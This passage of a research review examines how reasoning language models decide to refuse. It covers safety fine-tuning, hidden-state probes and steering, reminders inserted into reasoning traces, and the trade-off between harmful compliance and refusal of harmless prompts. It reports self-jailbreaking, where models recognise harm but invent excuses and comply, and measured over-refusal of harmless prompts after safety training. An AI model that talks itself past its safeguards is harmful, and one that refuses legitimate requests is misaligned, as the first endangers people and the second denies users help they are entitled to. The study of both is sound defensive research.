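A safety head resembles a linear probe, but its errors also change the model's weights, which pushes the model towards hidden states that separate safe from unsafe requests. The other objective hides the original request and trains the model to write the key sentence from the restatement alone. The full loss is

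L = L_text + 0.2 · L_heads + 0.2 · L_masked

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the words of the example traces. The two new terms enter only after 60% of the training, because adding them earlier hurt the model's learning of the text. The data contained 1,000 harmful requests and 915 harmless ones.

The table gives the average percentage of responses with the highest harm score, across six safety tests.

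| Training | 7B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.9 | 49.5 | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuning on example traces | 25.6 | 23.2 | 17.6 |
| Fine-tuning with safety heads | 18.5 | 16.7 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning with the hidden request | 24.8 | 22.3 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning with both | 17.8 | 16.3 | 11.1 |

The safety heads have no target words, yet they account for most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Giving the model extra practice on the words of the key sentence without hiding the request barely helped. This is good evidence that safe behaviour depended on more than how well the model had learned a cautious sentence.

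The heads may also have made the model more likely to treat any prompt as harmful. On XSTest, the 7B model answered 94.4% of the harmless prompts before safety training, 77.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 70.4% after the full method. The 8B and 14B models changed in the same direction. The researchers don't report over-refusal for the heads alone.

To test whether the hidden states had changed, Zhou and colleagues trained another version with the model's weights fixed, so the heads' errors could not change them. The heads' loss stayed high in this version but was lower in the normal one. They conclude that training strengthened the safety signal in the hidden states.

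The comparison probably exaggerates the change. With 1,915 examples in batches of 128, the heads of the two larger models received only about 30 updates. If they shared the model's learning rate of 0.00001, their weights barely changed. A high loss would then show that the heads had not learned to extract the information from the frozen hidden states, even if it was already there. Earlier probes easily found such information on familiar data. A fairer comparison would train separate probes to completion on both versions and test them on new requests.

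The attention results are more informative about the key sentence. Zhou and colleagues took the ordinary fine-tuned model's responses to 40 harmful requests and compared how much attention each model's last layer gave from the key sentence to the restatement and to the original request. Attention to the restatement was higher in the SafeKey model, while attention to the original request was similar in both models. This fits SafeKey's aim of making the key sentence depend more on the restatement, though attention weights don't show what information the model transfers.

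The researchers give examples in which only the SafeKey model expresses concern in the key sentence. They don't count how often such expressions appear before and after training, so it is unclear how closely changes in wording matched the improvement in behaviour.

### Six training methods on four models

Ri and colleagues applied SafeKey and five other methods to the four reasoning models from their probe experiment. They kept each method's data and training settings where possible. The table shows ASR (compliance with harmful prompts) and ORR (refusal of harmless prompts), in per cent, for three of the models.

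| Training | Qwen3-8B ASR / ORR | Phi-4-Reasoning ASR / ORR | GPT-OSS-20B ASR / ORR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
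| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

On the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, all six methods raised the ORR. None of the 24 combinations of method and model therefore lowered both error rates. Most lowered one and raised the other, and some raised both. R1-ACT, whose traces include an explicit statement that the instruction is harmful, increased compliance with harmful prompts in three of the four models.

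Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with different benchmarks. Fine-tuning R1-Distill-Llama-8B on STAR-1 reduced its attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 0.3%, but wrong decisions on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 25.2%. Training on safety traces does not reliably make a model safer. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SafeChain, another dataset of such traces, raised its attack success rate from 5.8% to 38.3%.

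A simple model shows whether training improved a model's judgement or only made it refuse more often. Suppose the model gives each request a danger score and refuses above some threshold. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in units of that spread, is

d′ = z(1 − ASR) − z(ORR)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Moving the threshold changes both error rates but leaves d′ the same. For Qwen3-8B, d′ is 0.43 before training, 0.42 after SafeKey, 0.63 after ThinkSafe, 0.78 after RAPO and 0.02 after STAIR. On this measure, SafeKey only moved the threshold. ThinkSafe and RAPO also improved the distinction somewhat, while STAIR nearly erased it.

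All these values are low partly because the test combines disguised jailbreaks with harmless prompts that sound alarming. A model that learned to react to alarming words could do worse than chance. After RAPO, GPT-OSS-20B refused 67.5% of the harmless prompts but only 56.0% of the harmful ones. A learned reaction to alarming words would explain this result, but so might a problem with the training. Ri and colleagues had to adapt RAPO to this model's output format, and the adapted version may not have worked as intended.

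They also measured how well a probe on the first token of the trace predicted refusal after training, and how often the trace switched between refusing and complying. They counted a switch as meaningful if it significantly shifted the final answers.

Training on external traces, as in STAR-1 and SafeKey, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11. The trained models' reasoning changed stance less often, but the number of meaningful changes stayed about the same. Training on the model's own traces, as in ThinkSafe and STAIR, preserved the AUROC and reduced both meaningful and other changes of stance. Ri and colleagues conclude that neither approach made the models' reasoning consistently more deliberative.

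The result for external traces allows a more favourable reading. The text may have gained some influence if the start of the trace predicts the outcome less well and a larger share of the remaining stance changes affect the answer. However, the unfamiliar style could also have made the outcome less predictable without giving the text more influence.

The two groups differ in training method as well as in the source of their traces. STAR-1 and SafeKey updated all the model's weights, whereas ThinkSafe and STAIR used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. ThinkSafe also penalised departures from the original model. Either LoRA or the penalty could have preserved the early refusal signal, regardless of who wrote the traces.

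### Reasoning training without safety data

Training on data unrelated to safety can also change safety behaviour. Yong and Bach compared nine models trained on subjects such as mathematics and programming with the models they started from. On StrongREJECT, the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and the reasoning models with between 60% and 95%. In many of these cases, the trace contained a statement that the request was harmful, followed by an excuse with no basis in the request, for example that the user might be curious or writing fiction. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

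The excuses don't seem to come from the reasoning data. One of the models, s1.1-7B, was trained on only 1,000 example traces, and Yong and Bach did not encounter "maybe the user", "hypothetical", "curious" or other frequent excuses in them. This counts against the idea that a model only copies phrases from its latest training. The phrases could still come from earlier training, since s1.1-7B started from a chat model already trained on a great deal of text.

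The models still recognised harm in more than 85% of the traces with such excuses. When asked directly, three reasoning models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. Every request was harmful, as in the test of SafeKey's restatements, so these results don't show how well the models would recognise harmless ones. But they make it unlikely that the models complied because they had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests.

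The researchers constructed two directions in the hidden states, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. For each direction, they gave the original chat model pairs of opposing instructions, such as always to help or always to refuse, and took the difference between the average hidden states over its responses. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

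At the end of a harmful prompt, before it had written any excuse, s1.1-7B scored much higher for compliance than the chat model, especially in later layers. Within the reasoning trace, an excusing sentence raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, the compliance score changed by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by +0.1.

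The rewriting usefully controls for the earlier text by keeping it the same, but it doesn't separate meaning from wording. A sentence about fiction or education contains words associated with harmless requests, and those words alone might change the score. Inserting the same sentence into a trace about a harmless request would help distinguish the effect of meaning from that of wording.

The score also does not reliably measure how harmful the model represents a request as being. The same harmful prompts looked safe when the direction was constructed from hidden states in the responses, but very unsafe when it was constructed from hidden states in the prompts. The score dropped at excusing sentences with both versions, so the evidence for a change within the trace is stronger than the evidence about its starting level.

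The steering results are evidence that both directions causally affect the model's behavior. Adding the perceived-harmfulness direction after an excuse made the model refuse more often, and so did subtracting the compliance direction. When the researchers asked the model to classify a harmful request, subtracting the compliance direction made it decline to help, while subtracting the harmfulness direction made it answer that the request was safe. The study doesn't report a comparison with random vectors, but a general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce these two distinct responses.

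Yong and Bach then retrained the chat model on the original reasoning data plus 50 traces from STAR-1. The ASR on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the added traces, and the compliance score, measured from hidden states, was also lower. Yet about 37% of the safe responses still contained excuses, so a monitor that counted excuses would have raised many false alarms about this model. The researchers don't report its over-refusal rate, so some of the gain may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

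### Separating changes in the text from changes in the model

When each model writes its own trace, a difference in hidden states has two possible sources. Let θ and θ′ be the model's weights before and after training, and x and x′ the traces it writes. If h(θ, x) is the hidden state for weights θ and text x, then

h(θ′, x′) − h(θ, x) = [h(θ′, x) − h(θ, x)] + [h(θ′, x′) − h(θ′, x)]

The part in the first brackets is the effect of training on how the model processes the same text. The rest is the effect of giving the trained model different text. SafeWork-R1's word frequencies cannot separate these two effects, because each version of the model wrote its own responses. SafeKey's attention comparison comes closer to doing so, because it used the same responses for both models.

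Even when models are compared on the same text, other differences between them can affect the results. *First Token Matters* compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a general chat model, but DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from a mathematics model in the same family. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the safety of OLMo 3 models at different stages of training, but notes that the training branches also differ in data and objectives. It therefore also tests Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. Because the weights stay fixed, this comparison can show the effects of the reasoning mode but not those of training.

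Even if training introduced a phrase, it may also have changed the model's representations, because learning when to use the phrase may require such a change. Suppose training teaches a model to write "illegal" with probability 0.9 after harmful requests and 0.01 after harmless ones. The last-layer states just before the point where the word would appear must then differ between the two kinds of request. The model has therefore learned to distinguish the requests, or at least to use a distinction it could already make in a new way.

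The training data determines what distinction the model has to learn. If all the examples are harmful, as in R1-ACT, the model could fit the data by labeling every instruction harmful. That strategy would fail on harmless examples like those in SafeKey's data, but the model may still be able to tell the two sets apart by alarming words alone. Minimal pairs like those of Wu and Wei would leave fewer shortcuts.

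Hidden states can also change without any new vocabulary, because some methods train them directly. SafeKey's heads and Luo and colleagues' method both do this, and the latter pushes the states for safe, unsafe and "rethink" traces into separate regions. A probe that works well after such training mainly confirms that the objective succeeded. It doesn't show that the model's safety words depend on the separated states.

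Researchers could isolate the contribution of the words by training two copies of a model on the same requests and answers. One copy would learn from traces with ordinary safety language, and the other from traces with a meaningless code in place of each safety phrase. If both became equally good at telling harmful from harmless requests, the English meaning of the phrases would have contributed little. If the copy trained on ordinary language did better, that would suggest that the model uses what it already knows about those words. None of these studies includes such a comparison.

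## Interventions: changing the hidden state and changing the text

Comparisons across training can't show whether a model's hidden states or the text of its trace determine the answer, so researchers also change one or the other in trained models. Steering experiments give good evidence that chat models use a representation of harmfulness distinct from their tendency to refuse. The text of a trace can also determine whether a reasoning model refuses, but most passages where a trace turns towards or away from refusal have no measurable effect.

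### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the hidden states mediates refusal in chat models. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, and erasing it made them refuse much less often. These results don't establish that the direction represents harmfulness, as later work often assumed, because a direction that only made the model begin its reply with "I'm sorry" would have the same effects.

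Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed template that follows it, just before the reply. For each position and layer, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused (μ_H) and for harmless requests that it answered (μ_A). They then scored any other state h by

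s(h) = cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_A)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two vectors point the same way.

The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Their hidden states mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request, but they grouped by refusal at the end of the template. A probe that reads the hidden state just before the reply may therefore detect the coming refusal rather than the harmfulness of the request.

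To test for a causal effect, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template, then added each to the hidden states of harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1.

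The harmfulness direction and the refusal direction can both cause refusal, so refusals alone can't show what either represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction switched the model's answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it tended to change the answer to "Certainly" although the request was still harmless.

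This is strong evidence that the model causally uses the harmfulness direction, because intervening on it changed two different behaviours in ways that fit its supposed content, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to do. The refusal direction seems instead to make negative replies more likely, whatever the question. Yong and Bach found a similar division in the reasoning model s1.1-7B, as described earlier.

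The harmfulness direction may represent dangerous subjects, such as weapons or drugs, rather than harm itself. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests from datasets such as AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and a probe trained on this combination can learn to recognise phrasing. Phrasing alone would not explain the switch to "Certainly", but an association with dangerous subjects might.

Their results on XSTest suggest that the score s does not simply detect alarming words. A classifier based on s at the end of the request correctly labelled between 79% and 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts that the models had refused. It also correctly labelled 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. Models may therefore give some harmful answers because they do not represent the request as harmful, and others even though they do.

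Harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. If this holds, the argument by Ma and colleagues about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is relevant to safety, because an SAE would tend to keep a stable refusal direction and could lose some of the more varied information about harm.

Steering can also change the reason a model gives for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes refusals for lack of knowledge from refusals for safety and finds a direction for each. Adding either direction to the hidden state on prompts that the models would otherwise answer generally raised refusal, most in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma. The choice of direction also influenced the stated reason, and because the prompts were unchanged, the added vector must have caused the difference in wording.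 Changing the hidden state can therefore lead a model to write about safety, but the experiment does not show whether the vector represents danger or only a style of explanation.

### Steering a model that also writes a trace

Most of this work used models that answer immediately. A reasoning model writes hundreds of words before answering, and those words can reinforce or counteract a change to its hidden states.

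*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* looked for refusal directions in four reasoning models. Erasing them increased compliance with harmful requests, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. The directions influence refusal, but some of the increase in compliance could come from general damage to the models.

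The trace may be one reason steering is less reliable. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they kept the model's original trace, it still refused most of them. Steering had a larger effect without any trace, and by far the largest when the model wrote a new trace under steering. The new trace preserved about half of this effect after steering stopped.

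The last result is the most relevant to the safety words because it shows that text can carry the effect of an altered hidden state to later steps. The researchers noticed that the original traces emphasised ethical reasons and the steered ones left them out. They did not check whether this held for all the traces, or whether removing the ethical sentences from an original trace would make the model comply. A steered trace may also contain the start of an answer, which could encourage compliance even if no safety words were missing. The experiment used only one model and no harmless requests.

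### Answering repeatedly from the same trace

To isolate the influence of the text, researchers can fix part of a trace and let the model answer several times from that point. Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut-off point, they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the score is

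v = 4q(1 − q)

The score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if four refuse and four comply. If one answer differs from the other seven, the score is 4 × 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.44. The continuation variance is the average of these scores.

If a fair coin toss decided each of the eight answers, the average score would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. The expected score for n independent answers with a true refusal rate p is 4p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

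The observed values were below 0.2 in all four models after 20% of the trace, and they fell further as the fixed part grew. An average of 0.2 could mean that each cut-off trace leads to the same outcome about 94% of the time, or that 23% of them leave the outcome entirely open and the rest settle it. In either case, the answer is usually predictable from a short piece of the trace.

Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly completes what the beginning has set up, and that the trace largely rationalises a decision already made. Low continuation variance does not establish that the trace is unimportant, however. For a single prompt, the total variation in outcomes has two parts:

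4q̄(1 − q̄) = mean of 4qₘ(1 − qₘ) + 4 · Var(qₘ)

Here qₘ is the refusal rate for trace m, and q̄ is the average over all traces for the prompt. The mean on the right-hand side is the continuation variance. The last term measures how much the outcome depends on which trace the model wrote. If four of the eight traces always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance, the continuation variance is 0 and the last term is 1, so the trace completely determines the outcome.

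*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* compared traces by sampling five for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampling five answers from each trace and scoring their compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, the scores for many prompts varied considerably less once the trace was fixed. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, although it was already low because the model refused most requests. The prompt and the weights stayed the same, so the text of the traces must have caused the differences in compliance between them.

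The two findings are compatible if the trace matters mainly near its beginning. For each model, the researchers examined 32 prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the trace. The outcome was usually settled within a few sentences for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after the first, but emerged more gradually for GPT-OSS-20B. Training could explain this difference, since GPT-OSS-20B had explicit safety training and R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to imitate another model's traces, but the models also differ in size and other respects.

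R1-Distill-Llama-8B did not need a warning word to refuse a request about identity theft, and small differences in how its opening framed the request had large effects. Its average compliance score was 0.07 after an opening that called the request "really concerning" and 0.00 after one that just noted that someone was asking. The score was 0.98 and 0.87 after two openings that took up the question as the model's own, but 0.18 after a third opening of that type.

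The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model. The researchers suggest that both models inherited associations between certain openings and outcomes. If so, the openings are learned wording that influences the answer.

Continuation variance also captures little of what happens between the cut-off points. Ri and colleagues appear to have made the model answer directly after each shortened trace, without writing the rest. If the model complied in all eight answers at 20% and refused in all eight at 100%, the variance would be 0 at both points even though the later reasoning had reversed the outcome.

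Comparing the same models with and without reasoning partly addresses this gap. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt in each condition and compared the majority outcomes. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Reasoning made three models more compliant overall and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little. The traces affect some outcomes but do not reliably improve the models' judgement.

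### Scoring changes of stance

Ri and colleagues then tested individual passages. They took 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, sampled four traces for each, and divided the traces into sentences. Three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. A trace changes stance when it goes from one leaning to the other.

For each change, the researchers cut the trace off at the last sentence with the old stance and again at the last sentence with the new one. They sampled 100 final answers from each point and calculated

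Δ = s · (q_after − q_before)

where q is the refusal rate, and s is +1 for a turn towards refusal and −1 for a turn towards compliance. A positive Δ means that the answers moved in the direction the text would suggest. The outcome counts as "locked" if q_before is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. A change is "meaningful" if the shift in the refusal rate is statistically significant and "performative" if it is not.

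Two invented cases show that the same sentence can accompany a performative or a meaningful change, so the sentence alone does not distinguish them. In the first, "Wait, this could be illegal" appears partway through a plan to answer. The refusal rate is 0.02 before the sentence and 0.04 after it. The outcome was locked, and a difference of two answers in 100 is well within chance, so the change is performative. In the second, the refusal rate rises from 0.40 to 0.85 after the same sentence. The outcome was not locked and Δ is 0.45, so the change is meaningful.

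Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained a change of stance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no significant effect, and 73% to 77% occurred when the outcome was already fixed. Of the changes with a significant effect, 87% to 98% shifted the answers in the stated direction.

The last figure is good evidence that most of the meaningful changes are real, because chance findings would go in the wrong direction about half the time. The text can therefore influence the answer in the way its English meaning suggests, but usually doesn't.

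The share of changes that had no effect is probably somewhat too high. With 100 answers on each side, a refusal rate of 0.40 has to change by about 14 percentage points before a standard test detects it, so smaller real effects count as performative. Locked outcomes also have little room to move in one direction. For example, a turn towards compliance cannot lower a refusal rate of 0.02 by much. A brief worry followed by a return to the original plan counts as two changes, and if the worry has no effect, the return will not either.

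The labels are also somewhat noisy. All three annotators agreed on 64.4% of the sentences, and all three disagreed on only 1.3%. A label that puts a change in the wrong place may make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

The method also does not isolate the effect of safety words. The text between the two cut-off points can include neutral sentences and several arguments, any of which might cause the shift. Most traces contain no change of stance, so the scores do not measure the effect of safety words in a trace that leans towards refusal throughout. Replacing those words with neutral ones and sampling new answers would test that effect.

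### Inserted safety reminders

Developers have tried to steer models by inserting safety reminders into their reasoning traces. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced SafeRemind, which adds a reminder when the model seems to be committing to a course of action.

The idea came from an analysis of 87 responses by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to harmful requests, in which GPT-4.1 labelled each paragraph of the reasoning traces. In the 49 traces that led to safe answers, 69 of 456 paragraphs (15%) questioned whether the content might be unsafe. In the 38 that led to unsafe answers, 23 of 523 did (4%). That is still more than one such paragraph for every two traces on average, although the researchers describe these questions as nearly absent from the unsafe group. The correlation does not show that the questions made the answers safer, because an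 easily recognised danger could lead to both the questions and the safe answers.

The model's uncertainty about its next token, measured as entropy, was lower on average before these questions than before other paragraphs (1.30 against 1.47). Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a decision. If the questions expressed hesitation, entropy might have been high. But a stock phrase would also produce low entropy. A model that has learned to begin such paragraphs with "Wait" will assign that word a high probability, so entropy will be low whether or not the model has made a decision.

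SafeRemind checks the entropy at the end of each paragraph and inserts a reminder if the value is below 0.5, at most once per trace. For comparison, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). The reminder is closer to a short safety policy than to a self-reflective "Wait". It begins with a question about whether the request is potentially harmful, followed by a list of types of harm, an instruction not to respond if any of them applies, and a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough.

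The effect on harmful requests was large. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged safe.

| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 53.0% → 90.0% | 67.0% → 98.0% |
| HarmBench | 45.0% → 90.5% | 57.5% → 95.0% |
| AdvBench | 51.9% → 93.5% | 71.0% → 98.1% |
| XSTest, harmful half | 75.0% → 96.5% | 76.5% → 99.0% |

For the Qwen-based model, the refusal rate on the harmless half of XSTest rose from 4.4% to 19.2%, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly, from 88.4% to 86.2%. Always inserting the reminder in the trace, without the entropy trigger, made every answer to JailbreakBench safe but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 31.6% and lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 79.6%.

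Kim and colleagues also let the model write its own reminder for each harmful request. This raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench to only 68%, compared with 90% for the fixed text. They found that the model's own reminders were often ambiguous in tone. The content of the reminder therefore matters, and some of the fixed text's effect may come from its explicit instructions rather than from renewed attention to harm. They did not compare the fixed text with a neutral sentence of similar length inserted at the same points.

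### An independent test

Ri and colleagues tested SafePath, PSR (progressive self-reflection) and a version of SafeRemind on their four models. SafePath starts the trace with "Let's think about safety first." PSR pauses every 32 tokens and uses a separate model call to check whether the text so far is harmful. If the answer is yes, PSR discards the last 32 tokens and generates them again, for up to four rounds. PSR changes the trace mainly by selecting what stays in it, whereas SafePath and SafeRemind add safety language.

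Each cell of the table gives the ASR (compliance with harmful prompts) and then the ORR (refusal of harmless prompts), in per cent.

| Model | No method | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
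| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

No method lowered both error rates in any model. Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods either have little effect or make models refuse more in general. They conclude much the same about training-based defences.

The results are more mixed on d′, the measure from the comparison of training methods that separates a change in judgement from a change in the threshold for refusing. With SafeRemind, d′ rises from 0.26 to 0.58 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which suggests that the model got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it falls from 0.36 to −0.10, because the model now refuses harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. It changes little for Qwen3-8B (0.43 to 0.36) and GPT-OSS-20B (0.76 to 0.82).

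The researchers also repeated the stance analysis. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, all three methods reduced both total and meaningful stance changes by more than 60%. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the reductions reached 95%. Ri and colleagues see this as a further loss of deliberation. But stance changes would also fall if a reminder led the model to decide early, so the reduction alone doesn't show that the models considered the requests less well.

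For Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath's short opening sentence had a large effect on refusal, while the models' own changes of stance usually had none. Words that influence an answer when software inserts them at the start may make no difference when the model writes them after the outcome is settled. An inserted sentence that changes the answer therefore doesn't show that the model's own safety words reflect an assessment.

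### Why the results for SafeRemind differ

Kim and colleagues report large safety gains, whereas Ri and colleagues found mostly a trade-off. Part of the difference may come from the method. Ri and colleagues tested a version that inserts a reminder after entropy drops suddenly relative to the preceding ten tokens, instead of using a fixed threshold at the end of a paragraph. It can insert up to three reminders, but each is only a prompt to reconsider whether the request is harmful, with no list of harms or instruction to refuse.

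The benchmarks differ too. Kim and colleagues mainly used direct requests, and their two main models answered many of those unsafely. Ri and colleagues chose disguised jailbreaks and expert-written prompts because their models already refused most requests in several of the standard sets. The choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the different results, since Kim and colleagues also tested SafeRemind against four jailbreak methods, and between 88% and 97% of the answers remained safe. But they had developed those attacks without the reminder in place, so a stronger attacker could adapt to it.

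The choice of metric probably matters most. Llama Guard doesn't penalize refusing a harmless request, so a model that refused everything would score close to 100%. Kim and colleagues also report refusal rates for both halves of XSTest, which allow a fairer comparison. With the reminder, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's refusals rose from 33.5% to 64.5% on the harmful half and from 4.4% to 19.2% on the harmless half. Its d′, a measure of how well it separates harmful from harmless requests, barely changed, going from 1.28 to 1.24. XSTest is the only benchmark where they use the same metric for both kinds of request, and the results there look like a shift in the threshold for refusing, much as Ri and colleagues would predict.

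That calculation depends on a crude measure of refusal. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "unethical". An answer that helps but warns that the act is illegal would count as a refusal, so the metric partly counts safety words. A phrase list can also miss refusals. Yang, Meier and colleagues compared a similar method with human labels for 50 responses and found that it caught only 36% of the refusals. Ri and colleagues used a vote of four classifiers, which depends less on particular phrases.

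The reasoning models in these experiments were all open-weight and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. The experiments measured only refusal, compliance and the harmfulness of the answer. Ri and colleagues note that they did not examine deception, privacy, factual accuracy or conversations with several turns, where safety words in a trace might have a different influence.
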